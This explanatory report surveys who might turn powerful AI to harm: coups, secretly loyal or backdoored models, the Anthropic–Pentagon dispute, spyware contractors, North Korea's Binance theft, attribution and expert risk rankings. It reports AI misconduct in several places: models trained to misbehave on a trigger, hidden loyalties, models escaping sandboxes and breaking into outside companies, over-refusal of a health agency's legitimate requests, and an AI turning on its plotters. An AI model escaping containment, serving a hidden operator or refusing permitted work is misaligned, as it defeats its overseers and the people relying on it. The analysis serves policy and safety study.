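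The company's leaders might keep the strongest models to themselves, citing security or productivity. If AI could do most AI research, the company might improve its models much faster than its rivals and gain a large lead. Few employees would need to know what the leaders were doing, and there would be fewer people to object.

Plotters would still have to turn this advantage into physical power. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group…*, describes three ways to do this. Plotters could take over existing armed forces, a private group could develop its own AI-controlled forces, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Company leaders might try to hack military robots or influence how they were trained. They might not need to control a whole army, since some past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop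 other forces from intervening.

Once in power, the plotters could use AI to replace civil servants, striking workers and eventually their own human allies. If the country they controlled was far ahead of all the others in AI, they might then dominate the rest of the world. Unless they did, the coup would be a disaster for one country but would not give anyone control of humanity.

#### What stands in the way

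The argument depends on technology that does not exist yet. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI would need to be far more capable than it was then. AI has improved a great deal since, and the discoveries in cryptography suggest that it is quickly gaining some of the necessary skills. But a coup that relied on disloyal military robots would be impossible until an army had replaced many of its soldiers with them, and no army has done so.

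Competition is another obstacle. If several companies have similar models, none has a decisive advantage, and each could help the government resist the others. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, though they think it is still serious if several are close. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which also makes a decisive lead less likely, unless a company is hiding a much better model or automated research lets it get far ahead.

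Company leaders also have less direct access to force than heads of state do. A president already commands an army and might only need to make sure its AI systems put the president's orders above the law. A chief executive would have to prepare in secret while depending on data centres, electricity and bank accounts that the state could cut off. Among the people Davidson and colleagues list, heads of state therefore seem better placed than company leaders. The two could also work together, with the company leader supplying the AI and the head of state supplying the army.

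Plotters would have to trust their own AI systems as well. Companies do not fully control their models even now. In July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A system that seemed loyal might help someone seize power and then take that power for itself. That danger might deter a careful executive, but a reckless one would probably go ahead anyway.

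Davidson and colleagues recommend strengthening these obstacles. Developers could train models to refuse to help with coups and share their strongest abilities with several independent organisations. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. A powerful leader might try to remove such rules, but the attempt would at least be a warning to others. The rules would also have to be in place before AI systems were capable enough to help with a coup.

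### Secret loyalties

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden tendency, trained into a model, to serve the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users. A company could sell such a model to a government that didn't know about the loyalty. The person behind the loyalty would then be an operator without anyone else knowing.

A chief executive or a head of state might want military AI systems that would take their side in a coup. A foreign intelligence service might want drones that refused to attack its own forces, and an ideological employee might want to make a model favour a cause. To get any of these, someone has to change how the model is trained, which in most cases takes inside access or the authority to give orders to people who have it.

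Chief executives have that authority, but for now they would normally need engineers to carry out the order, and any of those engineers could report it. Davidson and colleagues worry about a time when AI systems have replaced most of the engineers. An executive could then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them were running military equipment.

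According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme for a hidden operator in many different situations, though they may develop both soon. Simpler tampering already works. Researchers have trained experimental models that behave normally until they receive a particular signal, and then misbehave.

#### Steering a model in the open

Developers can also change a model's behaviour openly. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that governments and model developers are the two groups that can steer AI on a large scale. Chinese law, for example, requires AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Their example of a private owner is Elon Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. They also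 say that Grok was deliberately changed to promote claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed this on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

Whichever account is right, someone with inside access changed what Grok told a great many people. Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject in answers to unrelated questions. A model with a well-hidden loyalty would act on it only when it mattered, so ordinary use might never reveal it.

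Company insiders can keep a hidden function in a product secret for years, and official tests may miss it. Volkswagen, for example, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. The deception lasted for years and came to light after independent researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. Outsiders have the best chance of finding a hidden function if they test the product under realistic conditions.

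### Executives, employees and foreign agents

People who might tamper with a company's models have very different kinds of access. The table draws mainly on Banerjee and Aarne's descriptions of them.

| Who | Likely motive | Main advantage | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive or other senior leader | Personal power or political influence | Can override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need | The board, the law and colleagues who might speak out |
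| Researcher or engineer | Ideology or a grievance | Works directly on training and attracts little attention | Security checks, colleagues' reviews and prosecution |
| Employee working for a foreign state | Money, pressure or loyalty to that state | Has inside access and help from an intelligence service | Vetting and espionage laws |
| Foreign hackers with no one inside | Their government's orders | Have large budgets and experienced teams | The company's security and the risk of retaliation |

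Banerjee and Aarne judge that nation-states are the most likely to tamper with a frontier model. States have strong motives and large budgets, and some have sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial equipment. Their main deterrent is the risk of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try, and think terrorists would succeed less often than states. They don't consider criminals leading candidates, because ransomware and theft are easier ways to make money.

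This ranking is an informed judgement about one kind of attack and isn't based on a count of cases. It concerns threats to American AI, so the states it considers are mainly America's adversaries. It would not easily cover a case in which an American president ordered a company to make its models loyal to the White House. Its reasoning about foreign states is still convincing, because they have more to gain from compromising an American military system than almost any private group does.

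The categories also overlap. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer, the state is the operator as defined here, because it decides how to use the engineer's access. Security measures against insiders therefore also guard against states.

The insider most likely to misuse a company's AI may differ from the one who could do the most damage. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because the usual checks work less well on them. A security team can investigate a junior engineer who copies files at midnight, but it may report to the executive it ought to investigate. The danger would be greatest just after a breakthrough, when a company's leaders had a much more powerful model than anyone else and outsiders didn't know about it.

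### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company may want to limit what a government does with its models, and the government may refuse the limits. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, mentioned earlier, has tested who gets to decide how the models are used.

The American military had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

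Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

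#### The government's case

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected instead to a supplier having a veto over military decisions.

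Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, added the security argument that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the two limits. That is a serious concern, because officers who had to phone a company during a battle might not get an answer in time. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that its operations become uncertain if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

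#### What the courts decided

Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. In August, the court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The evidence undermined much of the claim about sabotage. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see how anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

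Officials' behaviour also made it hard to believe that they thought Anthropic would sabotage them. Michael was still negotiating the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, and wrote to Amodei that they were "very close". The NSA began using Mythos in April, according to news reports the court cited.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth was entitled to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At an earlier hearing, two of the judges stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and one called Claude a "black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Every large model is unpredictable and opaque,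 so this is a better reason for a government to be cautious about AI in general than to exclude one company.

The panel delayed the effect of its decision (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the government could otherwise punish any American company that refused the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

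#### Who controls a model after the sale

The military operates any model it has installed, whatever the courts decide. Anthropic's two limits were only terms in a contract, and the company had no way to check whether anyone was following them. It can refuse to supply new models, but Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One company's refusal can deny a government the best model for a while, but the government can still do the same thing with another model.

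A developer has more influence over a model before delivery than after, because it decides how to train it. In 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests as a safety measure, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A dishonest developer could use its control over training to build in a secret loyalty, which would not require access to the model after delivery.

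Michael's fear that a supplier could tamper with military AI is therefore reasonable in principle, though the government produced no evidence that Anthropic had done so or planned to. The fear applies equally to suppliers that accept all the Pentagon's conditions, since a company that meant to betray the military would have no reason to argue with it first. The department and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it. Testing every supplier's models as thoroughly, and checking for hidden loyalties as well as mistakes, would reduce this danger more than excluding the one company that objected openly.

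## What if the operator is neither clearly a state nor clearly private?

A government can pay a company to hack for it, shelter a criminal gang or arm a militia in another country. The company, gang or militia then acts partly for the state and partly for itself. Labelling such an operator "state" or "private" does little to identify who chose the target and who could have stopped the attack. In a few recent incidents, no human chose the target.

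### Spyware vendors and contractors

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone and read its messages without the owner noticing. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies, and Israel's Defence Ministry has to license its exports. The customer picks the target, so on this account the government is the operator and NSO is only a supplier.

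WhatsApp disputed that account in its 2019 lawsuit against NSO over attacks on about 1,400 devices. Its lawyers argued that a customer only had to enter a phone number and that NSO's systems did the rest. NSO replied that its customers ran the product. It also claimed the immunity that protects foreign governments from American lawsuits, arguing that it had acted for governments. An appeals court rejected that claim in 2021 because NSO is a private company. In 2025, a jury ordered NSO to pay about $168 million. The judge later cut that to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

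Control over the Pegasus spyware is divided between the government that buys it, which chooses the targets, and the vendor, which decides how the attack works and can cut the customer off. Such vendors sell advanced hacking to governments that have money but few hackers of their own. Adding AI agents to the package could also replace the analysts those governments need to read what the spyware collects. This matters most for domination, since spyware is a tool for watching and silencing chosen people, and vendors have no commercial reason to want mass deaths.

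Contractors can have even looser ties to the state. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company. The prosecutors said that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's two main security ministries and billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Sometimes a ministry ordered the break-in, and sometimes i-Soon hacked someone on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. The same employees could therefore be working on state orders or for the company alone, and a victim could not have told which.

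AI could make hacking on speculation more common. A contractor will do it if:

**chance of a sale × price > cost of the break-in**

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hacking company has a one in ten chance of selling the contents of an inbox for $50,000. The expected income is $5,000, so a break-in that takes $20,000 of staff time is not worth attempting. If AI agents cut the cost to $2,000, the break-in becomes worth attempting. Cheaper hacking could therefore lead to attacks that no government asked for, with governments buying the stolen data afterwards.

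### Criminals whom a state employs or tolerates

Governments sometimes recruit criminals instead of arresting them. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with using two criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. The attack affected at least 500 million accounts. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. According to the indictment, he helped the FSB spy on people and also searched the stolen emails for credit card and gift card numbers to use himself.

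More often, a state leaves criminals alone as long as they attack foreigners. In May 2021, a ransomware gang called DarkSide caused the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. President Biden said that there was no evidence the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with hackers living there. In January 2022, the FSB arrested members of another gang, REvil, at America's request, so Russia could evidently act against such gangs when it wanted to.

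North Korea's government goes further and steals for itself. In 2016, its hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million (Sabin, 2026, *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*). They have since concentrated on cryptocurrency, which is easier to move across borders.

### North Korea's theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, apparently the biggest theft of its kind on record. Two days later, the FBI blamed the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor, which had taken $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

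*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report that Binance published within a week. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for the wallets where the exchange keeps cryptocurrency downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with.

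In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a non-existent company put him through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive, and then asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they began emptying the wallets with stolen credentials.

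The attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in the first four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies. The theft may have lasted only 20 minutes, according to the research firm Chainalysis, and the attackers destroyed their tools and traces as they went. By November 3, companies had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

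*North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the FBI's accusation "a trite provocation". The evidence against North Korea is nevertheless fairly good. Cryptocurrency transactions leave a public record, and several private firms that trace them also connected the theft to TraderTraitor. According to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the FBI published the addresses holding the money and asked the industry to block transactions from them. Tying those addresses to a government is harder than tracing the money, and the public depends heavily on American officials to do it.

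If the FBI is right, the operator was a state that stole for money, as a criminal gang would. Outside experts told Kim and Kim that such thefts help North Korea withstand sanctions and pay for its nuclear programme. Subtracting the frozen assets leaves about $3.45 billion, more than three times the budget of the most expensive kind of attack in RAND's classification of attempts to steal model weights. Laundering will reduce that sum, but a poor country can evidently steal enough to pay for capabilities it could not otherwise afford.

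#### How much did AI matter?

The attackers clearly used AI at one point, since Binance itself reported that they used its internal AI tool. It is disputed whether they also used AI of their own. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that experts think North Korea may be using models to research targets, find weaknesses and deceive employees, but nobody has confirmed this in the Binance case. Changpeng Zhao, the exchange's founder, said that AI is "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026), but he has a reason to blame a new technology instead of Binance's security.

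Chainalysis found that the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved each one. That is good evidence of automation but weak evidence of AI, because an ordinary program can send thousands of transactions.

Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argued that only the victim's AI was new. The poisoned software, the false recruiter and the stolen credentials were all old methods, and "none of it required a model", he said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he isn't neutral, but his account fits Binance's timeline.

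The attackers may still have used AI for steps that did not require it, such as impersonating an executive on video. The head of Pindrop, another security company, told Sabin that North Koreans made up 1 in 47 job applicants across its customers in 2026, up from 1 in 343 a year earlier, and attributed much of the growth to cheap AI tools. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, but five months of patient work by a protected team seems to have mattered more.

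Binance's tool also suggests that, besides training, renting, downloading or stealing an AI system, an attacker can take over one that the victim has already connected to its own computers. As companies give AI agents access to more of their systems, people who can hijack those agents will have more to gain.

### Weapons and skills for armed groups

States have armed militias and rebels for centuries, and often lose control of the weapons. In the 1980s, the United States gave Afghan fighters Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. After the Soviet army left, the CIA spent years trying to buy the missiles back and recovered only some of them. In July 2014, a missile from a Russian army launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over territory held by Russian-backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. A Dutch court later convicted three men who had helped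 bring or use the launcher, and thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military plane.

Iran has gone furthest in passing on advanced conventional weapons. United Nations investigators have traced missiles and drones used by the Houthis, who control northern Yemen, to Iranian manufacturers, although Iran denies supplying them. The Houthis have fired such weapons at Saudi Arabia, Israel and merchant ships in the Red Sea.

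No state is publicly known to have given an armed group a nuclear or biological weapon, or one of its own secret AI models. Human skill is what has spread from war zones so far. Kempkey and colleagues cite a report that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Ukraine did not mean to train them, and Mexican cartels had begun using drones before that report appeared, so a patron's intention may matter less than it seems. Fighters who change sides or go home also take their skills with them.

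Governments have kept their worst weapons to themselves for good reasons. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that a state could not give terrorists a nuclear weapon and expect to stay anonymous. Of 37 terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally, investigators had identified the group responsible for 36. Few groups have a state sponsor, and most of those have only one, so identifying the group would leave few possible sponsors. A sponsor also has to worry that the group will use the weapon against a target the sponsor did not want attacked, or against the sponsor itself.

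This reasoning is weaker for AI models. Nuclear material can contain physical clues to its origin, but a group with a dangerous model might have downloaded it, stolen it or received it from any of several governments. A model is even harder to recover than a Stinger, because the group can copy it. But a state has less reason to give away its own model when the group can already download one a few months behind. A patron could add people who know how to use the model and machines to run it on.

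AI could also change how much armed groups need patrons. Kempkey and colleagues note that building a proxy network has taken decades of training, equipment and money, and they think AI might shorten that process. They are less confident in this than in their other conclusions about terrorism, because nothing like it has happened yet. The group in northern Yemen that wrote missile software with Claude shows how a militia might try to do for itself what a patron's engineers once did. Its test apparently failed, which suggests that such engineers are still useful.

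### When does a private group's act count as a state's?

International law has a test for when a state is responsible for an operator's acts. It is set out mainly in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard much of them as binding custom. A state is always responsible for its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their orders. Under Article 8, it is also responsible for private people who act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when carrying out the act.

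Instructions are the simplest case, because the state tells someone to do a particular thing. Control is harder to establish. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled on US support for the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed against Nicaragua's government. The court held that even this much support did not make the contras' crimes American acts. For that, the United States would have needed *effective control* of the operations in which the crimes took place. It was still responsible for its own actions, including arming the contras.

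In 1999, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser standard of *overall control*, under which a state could be found to control an armed group if it helped organise and plan the group's operations. The International Court of Justice rejected that standard for state responsibility in 2007. It held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica through the Bosnian Serb forces it supported, but had broken its duty to prevent the genocide.

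i-Soon shows how the test can split one company's work in two. If prosecutors are right that a ministry ordered i-Soon to break into a particular inbox, the break-in was an act of the Chinese state, because the company was following instructions. When i-Soon chose a victim on its own and offered the emails for sale afterwards, nobody in government had instructed it or controlled the operation. Being a regular customer would not be enough to change that. China could still become responsible for the break-in under Article 11 if it acknowledged and adopted it as its own, but secretly buying the results probably falls short of that.

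If TraderTraitor is a unit of North Korea's intelligence service, as American officials say, its thefts are acts of a state organ and nobody has to prove who gave the order. Even if Russia tolerated DarkSide, that alone would not make the group's attacks acts of the Russian state, because tolerating hackers is not the same as instructing or controlling them. Russia might instead have breached a duty to stop hackers it knew were using its territory against another country, but governments disagree about how far that duty applies to computer networks.

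The strict standard avoids blaming governments for everything their allies do, which is fair to a state whose advice a militia ignored. But it also gives states a reason to keep their instructions vague. A government that gives a proxy money, an AI system and a general idea of its enemies, and then asks no questions, may avoid responsibility for the attacks that follow.

### Tracing an AI agent on a rented machine

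Before a court can apply the test, investigators have to find out who carried out the attack. They look at the computers the attackers used, their tools, the language in their code, the hours they worked and where the money went. They combine this with intelligence from informants and intercepted messages. AI agents weaken several of these clues. An agent can work all day and night, write in any language and rebuild its tools for each victim. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same model, so the style of the code may identify the model but not its operator.

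Renting computers can make the operator even harder to identify. An operator in one country can use a stolen identity to rent machines in three others and have the AI agent move between them. The cloud companies might hold records of payments and logins, but police need legal permission in each country to see them, which can take months. If the agent uses an open-weight model, no developer has a record of its instructions.

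A small calculation shows what weaker clues do to a conclusion. Suppose investigators think at first that a particular state is as likely as not to be behind an attack. They then find a technique that appears in 90% of that state's attacks and 10% of everyone else's. The probability that the state did it becomes:

**0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%**

If AI makes the technique so easy to imitate that it appears in 60% of other attackers' attacks, the same discovery raises the probability to only 60%. Attackers have long imitated one another. Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left false traces that pointed to North Korea, and researchers needed some time to recognize them as fake.

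In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) consider what would happen if nobody could confidently identify an attacker. The three work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They point out that the threat of retaliation only deters attackers who expect to be caught. A country launching a nuclear missile must expect to be caught because satellites detect launches. A cyberattack, or a disease that takes a long time to show symptoms, might give no such warning, and AI could also flood investigators with disinformation about who was responsible.

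AI creates some new evidence, since a commercial service may hold an operator's exact instructions. Those would be better proof of intent than almost anything hackers used to leave behind, but outsiders may have to rely on the company's account of them, as in the GTG-1002 case. The money trail from Binance also shows that automating an attack doesn't hide everything. Thieves will probably remain traceable because they have to cash in what they took, but it will probably become harder to identify saboteurs, who can disappear after an attack.

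### Systems that no human is directing

Investigators who trace an attack perfectly might still find an AI system that nobody was directing at the time. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of environments designed to keep them off the internet. They then used a previously unknown flaw to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier, models reached the systems of three outside organisations. Neither company had told its models to attack these victims, so the break-ins were not malicious use.

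The European Union treated the companies as responsible. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6. Formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

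It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers think the law's research exemption applies to such tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the law's drafters had in mind tests that a company intended to run in the real world. A laboratory test that reached real victims by accident is harder to classify.

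#### The gap in security planning

Generous and colleagues argue that defence planners overlook such systems. Planners prepare for hostile states and for hostile people outside government, and in both cases they assume a human adversary who can be threatened. Threats of punishment might not deter a powerful AI system outside human control. It has no territory to bomb, and sanctions or lawsuits would have no effect on it. Once it could copy itself and obtain its own computing power, even destroying some of its machines might not stop it.

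They recommend studying such systems on isolated computers, keeping plans for detecting them out of the data used to train AI, and preparing teams to respond if one escapes. They also want the government to build a large AI facility for the national laboratories, so they have an institutional interest in describing the threat as new. Their argument is about systems much more capable than those in the July incidents, and they accept that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

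The obvious reply is that some organisation trained the AI system, chose to run it, gave it a goal and decided how securely to contain it. That organisation has managers who fear prison and owners who fear fines, so governments can deter it even if they can't deter the system. International law already holds states responsible in a similar way for soldiers who exceed their orders. This reply is convincing for the July incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each built the models, designed the tests and set up the containment.

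Responsibility is harder to assign when several parties contribute. One company might publish a model's weights, another build an agent from them, and a customer rent a server, give the agent a vague task and forget about it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the problem of many hands. They argue that the AI Act rests on the tacit assumption that regulators can divide responsibility among human actors with clearly defined roles, which is hard to do once agents act and adapt by themselves.

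Someone might also deliberately start a harmful agent and then abandon it. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up an early AI agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the internet for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but harmed nobody. The user was clearly its operator at the start. If a far more capable agent kept running after its user had died or lost access to it, identifying the user would not stop the agent, though it would help a court.

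The reply is therefore strongest as an argument about prevention, while Generous and colleagues mostly address what to do when prevention has failed. Governments need to plan for both. War would make responding after prevention fails harder. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that fighting could push armies and armed groups to use less controllable systems, and make it harder to notice that one had escaped, to tell whose it was and to intervene. They consider this the most speculative part of their work. A government under attack from an ownerless agent might well assume that its enemy had sent it, and retaliate against people who had nothing to do with it.

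## How do experts rank the possible operators, and do the rankings hold up?

Experts have more often ranked the dangers of AI than the people who might cause them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sums up their worries as two broad paths to catastrophe, in which humans either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The first path could involve an army, a cult or a company director. When experts do name an operator, their choice often depends on the question they were asked or on which operators their employer could stop.

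### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

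The experts did this twice, once for a "business as usual" scenario in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations take practical and affordable ones. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for four of the five risks the experts rated most severe. The last column adds who could be behind each risk, judging by the survey's definitions.

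| Risk | Business as usual | With affordable measures | Who could be behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Any operator, or an AI system that nobody controls |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | States, private groups or individuals |
| Centralised power | 18.0% | 11% | Whoever owns or controls powerful AI |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Developers and states that rush, without intending harm |

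The fifth risk, false information, covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, so it has no malicious operator.

The survey cannot show whether states or private actors are more dangerous. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category of weapons and cyberattacks includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone attackers using off-the-shelf tools, so an expert who feared the Chinese army could have given the same answers as one who feared a doomsday cult. The order of the risks is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the averages for the other three risks in the table.

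The experts also chose, from the whole list, the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8% choosing them, and centralised power second, with 23.5%. These correspond roughly to mass harm and domination, although the survey's definition of centralised power also includes unfair distribution of wealth, which can happen without anyone seizing a government.

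The one-in-five chance of catastrophe within five years covers both events that kill a million people and cyberattacks that cost $100 billion but kill nobody. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those estimates counted only events that killed more than about 800 million people.

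#### Responsibility for prevention

The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk, and gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. These ratings don't rank likely attackers, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability to act and causal influence. A developer could score highly because it was able to prevent an attack by somebody else.

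Still, the leaders of governments and AI companies are best placed to seek domination. One expert wrote of centralised power that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Government regulation is a sensible answer to a cult or a careless company, but it offers much less protection if the operator heads the government.

### Surveys and reports that do name operators

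In an older survey, from February 2021, the United Nations' crime research and counter-terrorism bodies asked 27 people from governments, companies, universities and international organisations how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously. UNICRI and UNCCT's *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021) reports that 44% answered "very likely" and 56% "somewhat likely", while nobody chose "unlikely".

The participants gave several reasons. AI was becoming cheaper and easier to use, and it could multiply the number of attacks that defenders had to face at once. Terrorists could frighten people even when an attack failed, and unlike governments, they did not have to respect civil liberties. Society was also growing more dependent on data and computers.

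The participants were right that terrorists would use AI. Boko Haram and several bombers have since done so. But the prediction was fairly likely to come true, because it had no deadline and a propaganda video would have been enough to fulfil it. The participants had also come to review a report on terrorism, and the question did not ask them to compare terrorists with anyone else. If someone had asked the same group about governments, the answers might have been just as unanimous.

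The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names different operators for different weapons. It says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. For biological and chemical weapons, its main concern is novices. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report describes an unsettled debate about whether AI helps novices or malicious experts more. If experts gain more, government laboratories and trained insiders become a greater concern than novices.

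Secrecy makes it hard to include states in any such comparison. Outside experts can read a terrorist's court file but not a state's current plan for a secret weapon. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the safety report as saying that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI.

Some reports deliberately leave out armies, which inevitably makes criminals look more important by comparison. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with contributors from many countries, lists misuse and crime among the most pressing risks. It says that experts do not yet understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe. It acknowledges that military AI is dangerous but does not examine it.

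### The attackers that AI companies plan for

AI companies have to imagine particular attackers when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The table paraphrases six of them. The middle column covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though most of the policies concentrate on the first two.

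| Developer | Attackers seeking such weapons | Attackers of computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training and small teams; for new kinds of weapon, teams with experts and more money | None described |
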